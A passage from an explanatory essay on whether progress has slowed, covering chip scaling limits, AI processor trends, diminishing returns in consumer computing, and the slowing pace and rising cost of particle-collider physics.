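Chips had already become much hotter than Dennard's rule implies. Manufacturers had kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations before the mid-1990s, and designers then raised clock speeds much faster than the transistors improved. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that power per unit area rose 30-fold in about two decades. By the time the voltage stopped falling, makers therefore had no room left for extra heat.

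The power a circuit uses is roughly proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is capacitance, $V$ is voltage and $f$ is clock speed. If a manufacturer shrinks transistors by a factor of 1.4 but cannot lower the voltage, power per area rises by 40 percent at the same clock speed and doubles if the clock speed also rises by 40 percent. Manufacturers responded by keeping clock speeds roughly steady from the mid-2000s and using the extra transistors in other ways.

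Designers put several processors, or cores, on a chip. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20 percent, the pair uses $2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.5 = 0.64$ times as much power as the single core. Adding cores helps only when programmers can divide a job into parts that run at the same time.

Specialised chips save energy differently, by avoiding most of the instruction fetching and data movement that use much of a general-purpose processor's power. AI suits them unusually well because most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides easily into parts. Rubin has 896 units for this purpose, and Google has its own specialised design, the TPU. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters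 of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 processors.

Both methods get more from transistors that no longer improve as they used to. Part of this gain can happen only once for any task, because a circuit that only multiplies matrices has little overhead left to remove.

### Factories and wafers

Smaller transistors also require finer printing. Manufacturers print a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. The finest line they can print in one exposure is about

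$$0.3 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $NA$ measures how wide an angle the lens collects. Before 2019, the best machines in mass production used a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an $NA$ of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. Finer patterns needed several exposures for each layer, and every exposure added cost. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print lines of about 12 nanometres at once. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them, and each costs well over $100 million.

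A leading factory cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and now costs about $20 billion. If a company spreads $20 billion over five years of production at 30,000 wafers a month, the factory adds about $11,000 to the cost of each wafer, before wages, materials or research. That figure doubles if the company sells only half as many wafers, so a manufacturer needs enormous sales to stay at the frontier. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, but only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel do now. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes TSMC's current building programme as unprecedented.

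TSMC's newest process in full production is N2, which it calls a 2-nanometre process, although no part of the transistor is that small. Production began in the last quarter of 2025, according to Jacobs's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. The transistor's gate now surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on plans TSMC presented in Munich in November 2026, lists the processes planned after N2. Customers can use each gain in the table for either higher speed or lower power.

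| Process | Planned or actual production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% |
| A16 | Around the end of 2026 | N2P | up to +10% | up to −20% |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | about +4% | about −10% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2P | up to +14% | up to −23% |

N3E belongs to the previous generation, and N2P is an improved N2. Under Dennard scaling, one generation gave 40 percent more speed and halved the power at the same time. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. IT之家 reports that this mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power, so only makers of AI chips want it so far, and that Nvidia is the first customer.

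Density now improves slowly too. Jacobs reports that N2 fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than N3E in a typical mix of circuits, and up to 20 percent more in pure logic. If a new process brings a similar gain every two years, density will take eight to ten years to double. One step is not enough to establish a trend, and TSMC promises 1.28 times the density in on-chip memory for A14. But even with gains of that size every two years, doubling would take almost six years.

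### Whether transistors still get cheaper

The cost of a transistor depends on both the price of a wafer and the number of working transistors on it:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{price of a wafer}}{\text{transistors per wafer} \times \text{share that work}}$$

When a new process doubled transistor density, each transistor was 20 percent cheaper even if the wafer cost 60 percent more. When density rises by only 15 to 20 percent, a 20 percent increase in the wafer price cancels the saving. IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20 percent in 2027. If they do, transistors made with an existing process will cost more, because their density stays the same.

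The journalist John Markoff claimed in 2015 that Moore's law had stopped reducing the price of computer components in 2013. Chace, in *Tech progress*, dismisses Markoff's wider pessimism as partly nostalgia and points to deep learning and social media. Those are good examples of innovation, but they aren't evidence about the cost of a transistor. Intel made a more relevant argument during the 2010s, that its own cost per transistor was still falling because its density gains outweighed the higher cost of wafers.

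Outsiders cannot easily tell what a transistor costs to make, because TSMC does not publish its wafer prices and the prices customers pay include its profit. Since few companies make the most advanced chips and demand for AI chips is high, prices could rise even while production costs fall. The density figures do show that any saving per transistor is now small compared with the 90% fall in five years that Moore predicted in 1965.

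### What still grows quickly

AI processors have kept improving rapidly despite this. The table compares the transistor count with several series from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per product, 1971–2026 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Speed of AI chips with 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% | 2.1 years |
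| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 150% | 9 months |

The speed figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which attributes the growth to both rising transistor counts and designs specialised for AI. The efficiency figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Energy efficiency used to improve faster across computing as a whole. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) cites Koomey's law, a trend in which the number of calculations per unit of energy had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s.

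Manufacturers often advertise much larger gains. SiliconANGLE reports that Rubin performs 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations a second), compared with 10 for Blackwell two years earlier. The number of transistors rose only 1.6-fold, so the remaining factor of about three must come from something other than added transistors.

Design accounts for some of the gain. According to Nvidia, an intermediate version, Blackwell Ultra, reached 15 petaflops with the same 208 billion transistors and manufacturing process as Blackwell. Much of the rest comes from lower precision. All of these figures are for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, while an 8-bit number can take 256. Circuits for short numbers are smaller, so more fit on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin's gain over Blackwell Ultra at 3.3 times with 4-bit numbers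 but only 1.6 times with 8-bit numbers, about the same as the increase in transistors. The 4-bit comparison is also uneven. Rubin's 50 petaflops is a "sparse" figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, meaning that it relies on skipping part of the arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaflops doesn't rely on this.

Rubin also uses more power, about 1.8 kilowatts compared with 1.4, so with 8-bit numbers it does about 24 percent more work per unit of energy. Nvidia claims that Rubin does up to ten times as much work per unit of energy as Blackwell on long AI tasks with many steps. That figure is for a favourable case and includes the benefits of faster memory and better connections between processors.

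For many uses, AI models work as well with 4-bit numbers as with longer ones, so lower precision is a real gain there. It doesn't help with weather simulations, which need many more digits. Precision also can't keep falling for long, because manufacturers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and a number needs at least one bit.

Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar mostly avoids this problem. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the result unchanged. It also corrects for inflation and gives more weight to the chips on which customers spent most. The 49 percent growth rate is therefore probably the best single figure for recent progress in AI chips, though it covers only three years and mostly one company's products.

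Arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models on long, multi-step tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power with 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. These tasks depend heavily on how fast a processor can fetch data from memory, and Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's.

### Is growth that needs rising spending exponential progress?

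The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If performance per dollar is still growing by 49 percent a year, spending must be growing by about 68 percent a year ($2.5/1.49 \approx 1.68$). This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending then accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power, and better or cheaper chips for the rest.

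Someone who thinks progress has been exponential can accept these figures, because total computing power determines which problems people can solve, whatever they pay for it. Kurzweil's model includes rising spending, and he could reply that customers spend more because chips keep getting more useful. Moore also assumed from the start that manufacturers would pay for improvements if they earned the money back. And performance per dollar, which leaves out growth in customer spending, still doubles every 1.7 years.

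The objection is that rising spending can hide the fact that a technology is getting harder to improve. Growth in performance per dollar depends on factories that cost twenty times as much as they did in the mid-1990s, and each doubling takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If spending on factories and researchers had stayed constant, progress would have been much slower. Spending also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If spending on AI chips began at 1 percent of national income and grew by 68 percent a year, it would exceed national income in a little over nine years.

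Both answers are right about different quantities. Chips have improved exponentially as products, since customers get a growing amount of computing for each dollar. That growth is much weaker evidence of how easily engineers can find the next improvement. Anyone who claims that technology speeds up its own progress also needs evidence about how easily improvements can be found, because the growth would have to continue without an ever larger share of the world's money and researchers.

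The recent data also give little support to Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI processors doubles every 1.7 years, which is longer than the one year he gave in 2001, although his figure was for whole computers. If spending on AI chips levelled off while performance per dollar kept growing at its present rate, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

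## Diminishing returns in consumer computing

Few people buy AI processors, so most notice better chips only when they replace a laptop or a phone, and the change is smaller than it used to be. The computer architect David Patterson recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018) that people once threw out working desktops because a friend's new one was so much faster. Transistor counts have doubled many times since then, but owners no longer see a matching improvement.

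### How fast one program runs

Part of the reason is that a single program no longer runs much faster on each new processor. The usual test is SPECint, a set of ordinary programs that engineers time on each new processor. The table shows how fast the best score grew, and how much faster a new computer was than one bought four years earlier. The first growth rate comes from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, and the others come from slides by Thompson (2020), an MIT researcher.

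| Period | Growth per year | Speed compared with a four-year-old computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 5.3 times |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 2.3 times |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 1.6 times |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 1.2 times |

The last rate may exaggerate the slowdown. It covers only three years, and *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) notes that Intel was introducing new manufacturing processes more slowly at the time.

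Newer figures are less direct. PassMark, which collects test results from Windows PCs, found that the average processor score rose 9.5 percent for desktops and 13.9 percent for laptops in 2024 (TechSpot, 2025). Early in 2025 it reported the first fall since its records began in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance*, 2025). But the fall was small, and Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025) notes that the figures covered only 41 days. The scores also depend on who chooses to run the test, and they combine the work of all of a processor's cores, so they are a poor guide to the speed of one program. Even so, the gains in 2024 were far below 52 percent.

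Thompson's slides show that growth in performance per dollar also slowed, from 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. The 8 percent figure is probably too low. It comes from official producer prices, and Byrne and colleagues found that official statistics missed much of the improvement in processors in roughly those years.

### Amdahl's law

Clock speeds rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, according to Thompson. Instead, they levelled off when Dennard scaling ended, and a typical fast chip of 2018 had six cores at 4 gigahertz.

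If a share $p$ of a task divides perfectly among $n$ cores and the rest has to run on one core, Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Suppose that a laptop with one core takes ten seconds to export a document and that 80 percent of the work can be split among several cores. Four cores finish in 4 seconds and sixteen cores in 2.5 seconds. Going from 16 to 32 cores saves only another quarter of a second. The remaining 20 percent of the work still takes one core two seconds, so the export can never be more than five times as fast.

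The same formula applies to any part of a task that doesn't improve. In an example from the OpenPOWER Foundation, a computer spends 60 percent of its time waiting for data from disks or a network. A processor ten times as fast makes it only 1.56 times as fast overall. A faster processor is similarly limited in how much it can speed up a laptop loading a web page over a slow connection.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but people with more cores may take on larger tasks. Someone who edits video can work at a higher resolution, which mostly adds work that divides easily among cores. Total performance has therefore held up better than the speed of a single program. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) finds that SPEC integer scores have mostly kept pace with Moore's law, depending more over time on the number of cores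 and less on the speed of each. But someone who writes letters and reads the news has few larger tasks to take on.

### From the keyboard to the screen

The programmer Dan Luu suspected that computers were slower than the ones he used as a child. For *Computer Latency: 1977–2017*, he filmed machines with a high-speed camera and measured the time from when a key began to move until the character had fully appeared. The table gives some of Luu's results, rounded to the nearest 10 milliseconds.

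| Computer | Year | Transistors in processor | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 3,500 | 60 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 3,500 | 30 |
| iMac G4 | 2002 | 11 million | 70 |
| Fast desktop, 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 2 billion | 50 |
| Same desktop, 60 Hz screen | 2014 | 2 billion | 80 |

A 2014 MacBook Pro took 100 milliseconds to show a character, according to Ink & Switch's *Slow Software*. One recent desktop, in its default configuration, took longer to do this than a packet of data takes to travel around the world.

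Luu's tests of the fast desktop with different screens help to explain these delays. If the screen redraws $r$ times a second, his estimates imply that the delay is about

$$36 + 2.5 \times \frac{1000}{r} \text{ milliseconds.}$$

At 60 redraws a second, this comes to 78 milliseconds, close to the 80 he measured. Finished images wait in a queue for about two and a half redraws, and a faster processor can't shorten that wait. The keyboard accounts for some of the other 36 milliseconds, because it may check its keys only 100 to 200 times a second, compared with 556 on the Apple IIe. The operating system then passes the keystroke from one program to another, and the keystroke may have to wait at each step. On the Apple IIe, one simple program wrote the character directly into the display's memory.

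The amount of work computers can do per second has improved much more than their response times. *Latency lags bandwith* (2004) found the same pattern across many kinds of hardware. Adding cores does not change this, since it may increase total work without making any one response faster.

Luu tested machines he happened to come across, and his survey ended in 2017, when some tablets and gaming computers had already returned to the response times of the early 1980s. Typing is also an unfavourable test for modern machines, which start programs and open large files far faster than computers that relied on floppy disks. It is also unclear how much the extra delay matters. Ink & Switch says people start to notice a delay at about 70 milliseconds when they tap a screen, but knows of no study that has measured this threshold for typing. Still, the results show that a computer can have hundreds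 of thousands of times as many transistors as an older one without responding any faster to its user.

### Software growth and replacement cycles

Software has absorbed much of the improvement in hardware. Hennessy and Patterson explain that faster processors let programmers trade performance for productivity. Many programmers now use JavaScript or Python instead of more efficient languages such as C. They can write a program sooner, but the computer must do more work to run it. Web pages use JavaScript heavily, so the visitor's device does that extra work.

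Users have received part of the benefit of faster chips as cheaper and more varied software, which speed tests don't measure. If a company can write an app in half the time, its customers may get more features or pay less. Luu gives the similar example of a keyboard with its own programmable processor, which can respond more slowly than one with a simple dedicated circuit but is cheaper to design and lets its owner change what the keys do.

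People have responded to smaller gains by keeping their devices longer. Thompson and Spanuth cite Intel's chief executive, who said in 2016 that owners were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Americans replaced their smartphones after 23 months on average in 2014 and after 31 months in 2018.

Longer replacement cycles could mean that new devices offered less, but there are other explanations. American phone companies were moving away from two-year contracts that hid the price of a new phone in the monthly bill, so customers began to see what an upgrade cost. Phones may also have become more durable. Buyers also get better value from a device that stays useful for six years instead of four.

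### The logarithm of performance

A more general argument is that each doubling of performance brings about the same benefit, however fast the computer already is. In that case the benefit $B$ rises with the logarithm of performance $P$:

$$B = a + b \log_{10} P$$

If performance grows exponentially, at a rate $g$ from a starting level $P_0$, then after $t$ years

$$B = a + b \log_{10} P_0 + b\,t \log_{10}(1+g),$$

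which is a straight line. Exponential progress in hardware then produces linear progress for the people who use it.

The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which studied five uses of computers. The US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Each tenfold increase reduced the error in its temperature forecasts by only about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0 between 1972 and 2017. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other.

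The computation required multiplies as a chess program looks further ahead or a weather model's resolution increases. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at each turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. A weather model needs eight times as much computation to double its resolution.

However, whether a gain counts as linear depends partly on the scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of $D$ points means the odds of winning are $10^{D/400}$ to 1, ignoring draws, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by four. Measured in odds, the benefit still grows exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. The weather result doesn't have this problem, because a degree is the same size at every level of accuracy. None of the five uses is a consumer product, and the estimate for one of them, predicting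 protein shapes, rests on only five data points.

A new laptop makes less difference than it once did because single-program speed now grows more slowly. At 52 percent a year, performance rises tenfold in five and a half years, but at 4 percent it takes almost sixty. The logarithmic argument also can't explain the change by itself, because if each doubling brings the same benefit, steady doubling should make every replacement feel equally worthwhile. For tasks that are already fast enough, further doublings bring even less benefit than a logarithm predicts, since nobody gains from a letter that opens in a hundredth of a second instead of a fiftieth.

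### When more performance opens a new use

Some improvements are worth much more than the one before. A video with 25 frames a second gives a device 40 milliseconds to prepare each frame. A device that needs 80 can't play the video properly. Doubling its speed makes the video watchable, but doubling it again only saves some battery power. Similarly, digital photography became a substitute for film once ordinary people could afford a camera that recorded enough detail for a good print. Extra detail has mattered less since then.

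Smartphones crossed several such thresholds at once. Hennessy and Patterson credit cheaper performance with creating new classes of computer, including the personal computer in the 1980s and later the smartphone. They note that a phone costing less than $500 could match the world's fastest computer of 1993, which cost $50 million. Putting that much computing power in a pocket brought a larger benefit than just another equal step on a logarithmic scale would suggest.

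These cases are compatible with the logarithmic argument if it describes an average. If every few doublings open a new use of about the same value, the total benefit rises in steps around a straight line. A period with little visible change could be a flat stretch between steps, or the most valuable uses may have already arrived. Hardware trends alone are not enough to tell which.

John Markoff, the journalist who thought that chips had stopped getting cheaper, took the second view in 2015, claiming, as Chace reports, that no profound innovation had appeared since the smartphone in 2007. He dismissed AI because it had not produced a conscious mind, and thought augmented reality might be the next major platform. Seven years later, language models became useful to millions of people without being shown to be conscious, so his pessimism about AI was a poor guide to what people would soon use.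 But people did not need to buy a new kind of device to use these models.

### From the device to the data centre

People can use language models on old phones and cheap laptops because the device sends each question over the internet to a data centre, where processors calculate the answer. Hennessy and Patterson describe an earlier example, Google Translate, in which a phone photographs a sign and a data centre reads and translates the text.

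In 2013, Google considered what would happen if 100 million people spoke to their phones for three minutes a day. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Patterson, 2023) reports that handling their speech with ordinary processors would have required twice as many data centres. Google designed its TPU chips instead, and had them running fifteen months after the project began. Users got better speech recognition without a faster processor in their phones.

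Data centres also avoid some of the limits on laptops. Amdahl's law restricts how much many cores can speed up one person's task, but a data centre handles mostly independent requests from thousands of people at once. It also has enough work of one kind to justify specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that when ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year, a company had to build about 83,000 specialised chips to recover their extra cost, even if they were 100 times as fast. At 8 percent a year, 15,000 were enough. They expect computing to divide into a fast lane for tasks that suit such chips and a slow lane for everything else. AI is in the fast lane, and much everyday laptop software is in the slow one.

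Consumers now compete with data centres for parts as well. From late 2025, memory manufacturers gave priority to AI servers, and the resulting shortage sharply raised the price of the ordinary memory in PCs and phones. For a time, a dollar bought less memory than it had a year earlier, and some device manufacturers raised their prices. Growth in data centres can therefore make a new device worse value even while it improves the services the device can use.

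Slow improvement in laptops and phones is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than it would have been in 1995, when home computers did nearly all their work locally. Someone who keeps a phone for five years may get much better translation, search and AI during that time. People may even replace their phones less often as a result, since an old phone can use most of the same services as a new one. The improvement then shows up in subscriptions or in free services, whose value is hard to measure, rather than in the speed of people's devices.

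## Particle physics since the Standard Model

The chips in phones and data centres rely on laws of physics known by the 1930s. Some defenders of the stagnation thesis think that progress in fundamental physics has slowed too, because physicists have not replaced the Standard Model in the half-century since they completed it. One can test this by counting the later discoveries that surprised physicists and by looking at what the experiments cost.

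### What the theory contains

In the Standard Model, the protons and neutrons in an atom's nucleus consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Electrons surround the nucleus. A fourth particle, the neutrino, is extremely light and passes through almost anything. Each of these four has two heavier versions, which makes twelve matter particles, six of them quarks. Most of the heavier ones decay almost at once, so ordinary matter doesn't contain them.

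Other particles carry the forces. The photon carries electromagnetism, and gluons carry the strong force, which holds quarks together. The W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The last particle is the Higgs boson, a ripple in a field that fills all of space. Elementary particles such as the electron get their mass by interacting with this field.

Theorists proposed most of the Standard Model between 1961 and 1973. Sheldon Glashow published the first version of a joint theory of electromagnetism and the weak force in 1961. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed quarks, and Peter Higgs and several others worked out how a field could give mass to force carriers. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam combined Glashow's theory with the Higgs field in 1967 and 1968. The theory of the strong force followed in 1973. That year Makoto Kobayashi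 and Toshihide Maskawa also argued that there should be six quarks, although experimenters had evidence for only three.

### What experimenters have found since 1974

| Year | Discovery | Had theorists predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Charm quark | Yes, by 1970 |
| 1975 | Tau, a heavy relative of the electron | No |
| 1977 | Bottom quark | Yes, in 1973 |
| 1979 | Gluon | Yes, by 1973 |
| 1983 | W and Z bosons | Yes, in the 1960s |
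| 1995 | Top quark | Yes, in 1973 |
| 1998 | Neutrinos have mass | Not in the Standard Model |
| 2000 | Tau neutrino | Yes, after the discovery of the tau |
| 2012 | Higgs boson | Yes, in 1964 |

Only the tau and the mass of the neutrino went beyond what the theory had led physicists to expect. Physicists already had some reason to suspect that neutrinos have mass. In 1957 Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that neutrinos might change from one kind into another, which they can do only if they have mass. Since the late 1960s, detectors had also counted fewer neutrinos from the Sun than predicted. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan found that fewer muon neutrinos arrived from below, after crossing the Earth, than from above, because some had changed into another kind on the way.

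Confirming a prediction could still be hard, because the theory did not specify the masses of the top quark or the Higgs boson. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV (a billion electronvolts). Fermilab's *Tevatron Milestones*, a chronology of the American collider that found the top quark, records that by March 2011 the collider's experiments had excluded a Higgs mass between 157 and 173 GeV and favoured one between 115 and 156 GeV. The next year, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, found the Higgs boson with a mass of 125 GeV.

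The LHC's experiments have also discovered more than 85 hadrons, according to CERN. Hadrons are particles made of quarks, so these are new combinations of known parts and add nothing to the list of elementary particles. Physicists have still learned a good deal about the strong force from them.

Surprises were more common in the forty years before 1974. Experimenters found the muon, a heavier version of the electron that no theory had called for, in 1936, and particles containing strange quarks in 1947. They showed in 1957 that the weak force distinguishes left from right, and in 1964 that it treats matter and antimatter differently. Although the size of such discoveries can't be measured, this record strongly suggests that the discovery of new laws has slowed.

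### What the theory leaves out

Progress slowed even though physicists still had unanswered questions. The Standard Model, for example, does not include gravity. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity well, but when physicists combine it with quantum theory in the usual way, the calculations stop making sense at about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV, almost a million billion times the energy of an LHC collision.

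The Standard Model has no particle that could be dark matter. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them, and observations of the early universe indicate about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. The theory also does not explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

Neutrino mass is the one gap that an experiment on particles has revealed directly. The original theory gave neutrinos no mass, and physicists know more than one way to add it. In a popular proposal, each light neutrino has a very heavy partner, and the masses obey

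$$m_\nu \approx \frac{m_D^2}{M},$$

where $M$ is the partner's mass and $m_D$ is a mass that comes from the Higgs field. At least one neutrino has a mass of about 0.05 electronvolts or more. If $m_D$ is 100 GeV, similar to the masses of the heaviest known particles, the partner's mass is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> GeV, which no conceivable collider could reach. If $m_D$ is only as large as the electron's mass, $M$ is about 5,000 GeV, within the LHC's range of energies, though such a particle might interact too weakly to show up. So even where physicists know that something is missing, they don't know whether they could build a machine to find it.

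### The energy frontier

Energy can turn into mass, so finding a heavier particle usually takes a more energetic collision. Early accelerators fired particles at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy on pushing the debris forwards. When a fast proton of energy $E$ hits a stationary one of mass $m$, the energy available for new particles is about

$$\sqrt{2E\,mc^2}.$$

A 7,000 GeV proton that hits a stationary target provides only about 120 GeV of usable collision energy, but two such protons that meet head-on provide 14,000 GeV. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, use this example to explain why physicists turned to colliders. They count 31 colliders since the 1960s.

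By one estimate, collision energy rose tenfold per decade on average until the early 1990s. *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* (Tigner, 2001) gives a slightly slower pace of almost a hundredfold every 25 years. An older rule, from the accelerator physicist M. Stanley Livingston, is that energy rises tenfold every six years. Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, a later version of his chart, rates each collider by the beam energy that a machine with a stationary target would need to produce the same collision energy. Collision energy grows with only the square root of that beam energy, so a tenfold rise on the chart is about a threefold rise in collision energy. Livingston's rule therefore implies a tenfold rise in collision energy every twelve years, which agrees with Tigner's figure.

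The table compares the leading proton colliders, with energies in TeV (thousands of GeV). The first, CERN's ISR, began operating in 1971. The Tevatron produced its first 1.8 TeV collisions in November 1986.

| Period | From | To | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1986 | ISR, 0.063 | Tevatron, 1.8 | 25% | 10 years |
| 1986–2022 | Tevatron, 1.8 | LHC, 13.6 | 6% | 41 years |
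| 2022 to after 2070 | LHC, 13.6 | Proposed proton collider, 100 | 4% at most | at least 55 years |

Energy rose 29-fold in the first 15 years and 7.6-fold in the next 36. At the old rate of tenfold per decade, the leading machine of 2022 would have reached about 7,000 TeV. The machine in the last row has not been approved, and its figures come from Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026), a Brazilian report on CERN's plans.

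The trend broke partly because the US Congress voted in 1993 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a 40 TeV machine already under construction in Texas. If it had opened around 2000, energy would have risen 22-fold in about 14 years, still close to tenfold per decade. Tigner argued that accelerators were far from a technical limit, since the power needed for proton machines becomes prohibitive only above hundreds of TeV. He blamed cost and a culture in which university physicists had left accelerator design to specialists.

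Energy also understates how much colliders have improved. The number of times a particular reaction occurs depends on the collider's luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it produces. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report that luminosity rose more than a million-fold in fifty years. They give a rough formula for the heaviest particle that a proton collider can discover:

$$M \propto E^{2/3} L^{1/6}$$

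Here $E$ is the collision energy and $L$ is the luminosity added up over the machine's lifetime. Collecting ten times as much data raises the limit by 47 percent, about as much as building a machine with 78 percent more energy. Each further gain therefore requires far more data.

### What the next collider would cost

Collider builders, like chip manufacturers, face rising project costs even as each unit of performance gets cheaper. Tigner estimates that over forty years the nominal cost per GeV fell about tenfold while the highest energy rose almost 2,000-fold, so the price of a leading machine rose about 200-fold. After inflation, the rise was roughly 20-fold. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) finds that the cost per GeV fell from 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's 1959 synchrotron to 0.3 million for the LHC, at 2008 prices.

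*Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) puts the cost of the LHC at about $10 billion in 2017 dollars and takes this as the most the world could afford for a future collider. Experimental accelerators that use waves in plasma might lower the cost, because they can speed up particles over much shorter distances, but the same paper puts colliders of this kind more than two decades away. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) finds no sudden advance equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

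CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade. It should restart in 2030, and until then no machine will collide particles at such high energies. The upgraded collider should have up to ten times the luminosity of the original design, and CERN plans to run it until 2041.

In May 2026 the CERN Council chose the electron–positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as its preferred next project. The choice is a recommendation, and the decision itself is due by 2028 (CERN 2026). The ring would be 90.7 kilometres long, more than three times the length of the LHC. Swissinfo's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe* puts the cost at about 15 billion francs, or nearly $19 billion. That is about thirteen times CERN's annual budget in 2020.

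The FCC-ee's collisions would reach 0.365 TeV, which is below the current record but above the 0.21 TeV reached at LEP, the electron–positron collider that CERN closed in 2000. Electrons have no smaller parts, so their collisions are much easier to interpret than those of protons, and the machine could measure known particles very precisely. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that the FCC-ee is expected to produce 6 trillion Z bosons over 15 years. LEP's experiments recorded about 17 million. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so it could be about 600 times smaller than at LEP, though other errors would then matter more.

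CERN's planned successor to the Large Hadron Collider is not yet fully funded. NewsNowGR's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)* reports that CERN's own budget covers only half the cost, and that the project would still be 2 to 3 billion euros short even with help from the European Union, the United States and private donors. It also reports that some physicists fear the project would use up the field's funding for decades and leave little for other designs. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has doubted that Europe can afford the machine, which is expected to begin operating in the late 2040s if the CERN Council approves it.

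Other governments are cautious. China has a similar design, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, but its leaders said in late 2025 that the country's next five-year plan did not include it. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reports that Britain has withdrawn support for upgrading LHCb, one of the LHC's four main experiments. David Politzer, who shared a Nobel Prize for his part in the 1973 theory of the strong force, was among the scientists who condemned the decision. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls that people at Fermilab were still sad years after Congress cancelled the Texas machine, and considers Europe's proposed collider far from guaranteed.

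### Supersymmetry and dark matter

Many physicists expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs boson, mainly because of a puzzle about the Higgs mass. Quantum corrections to the square of this mass grow with the square of the highest energy at which the Standard Model still holds. If the model holds up to 10<sup>19</sup> GeV, the corrections have to cancel to more than thirty decimal places to leave a mass of 125 GeV.

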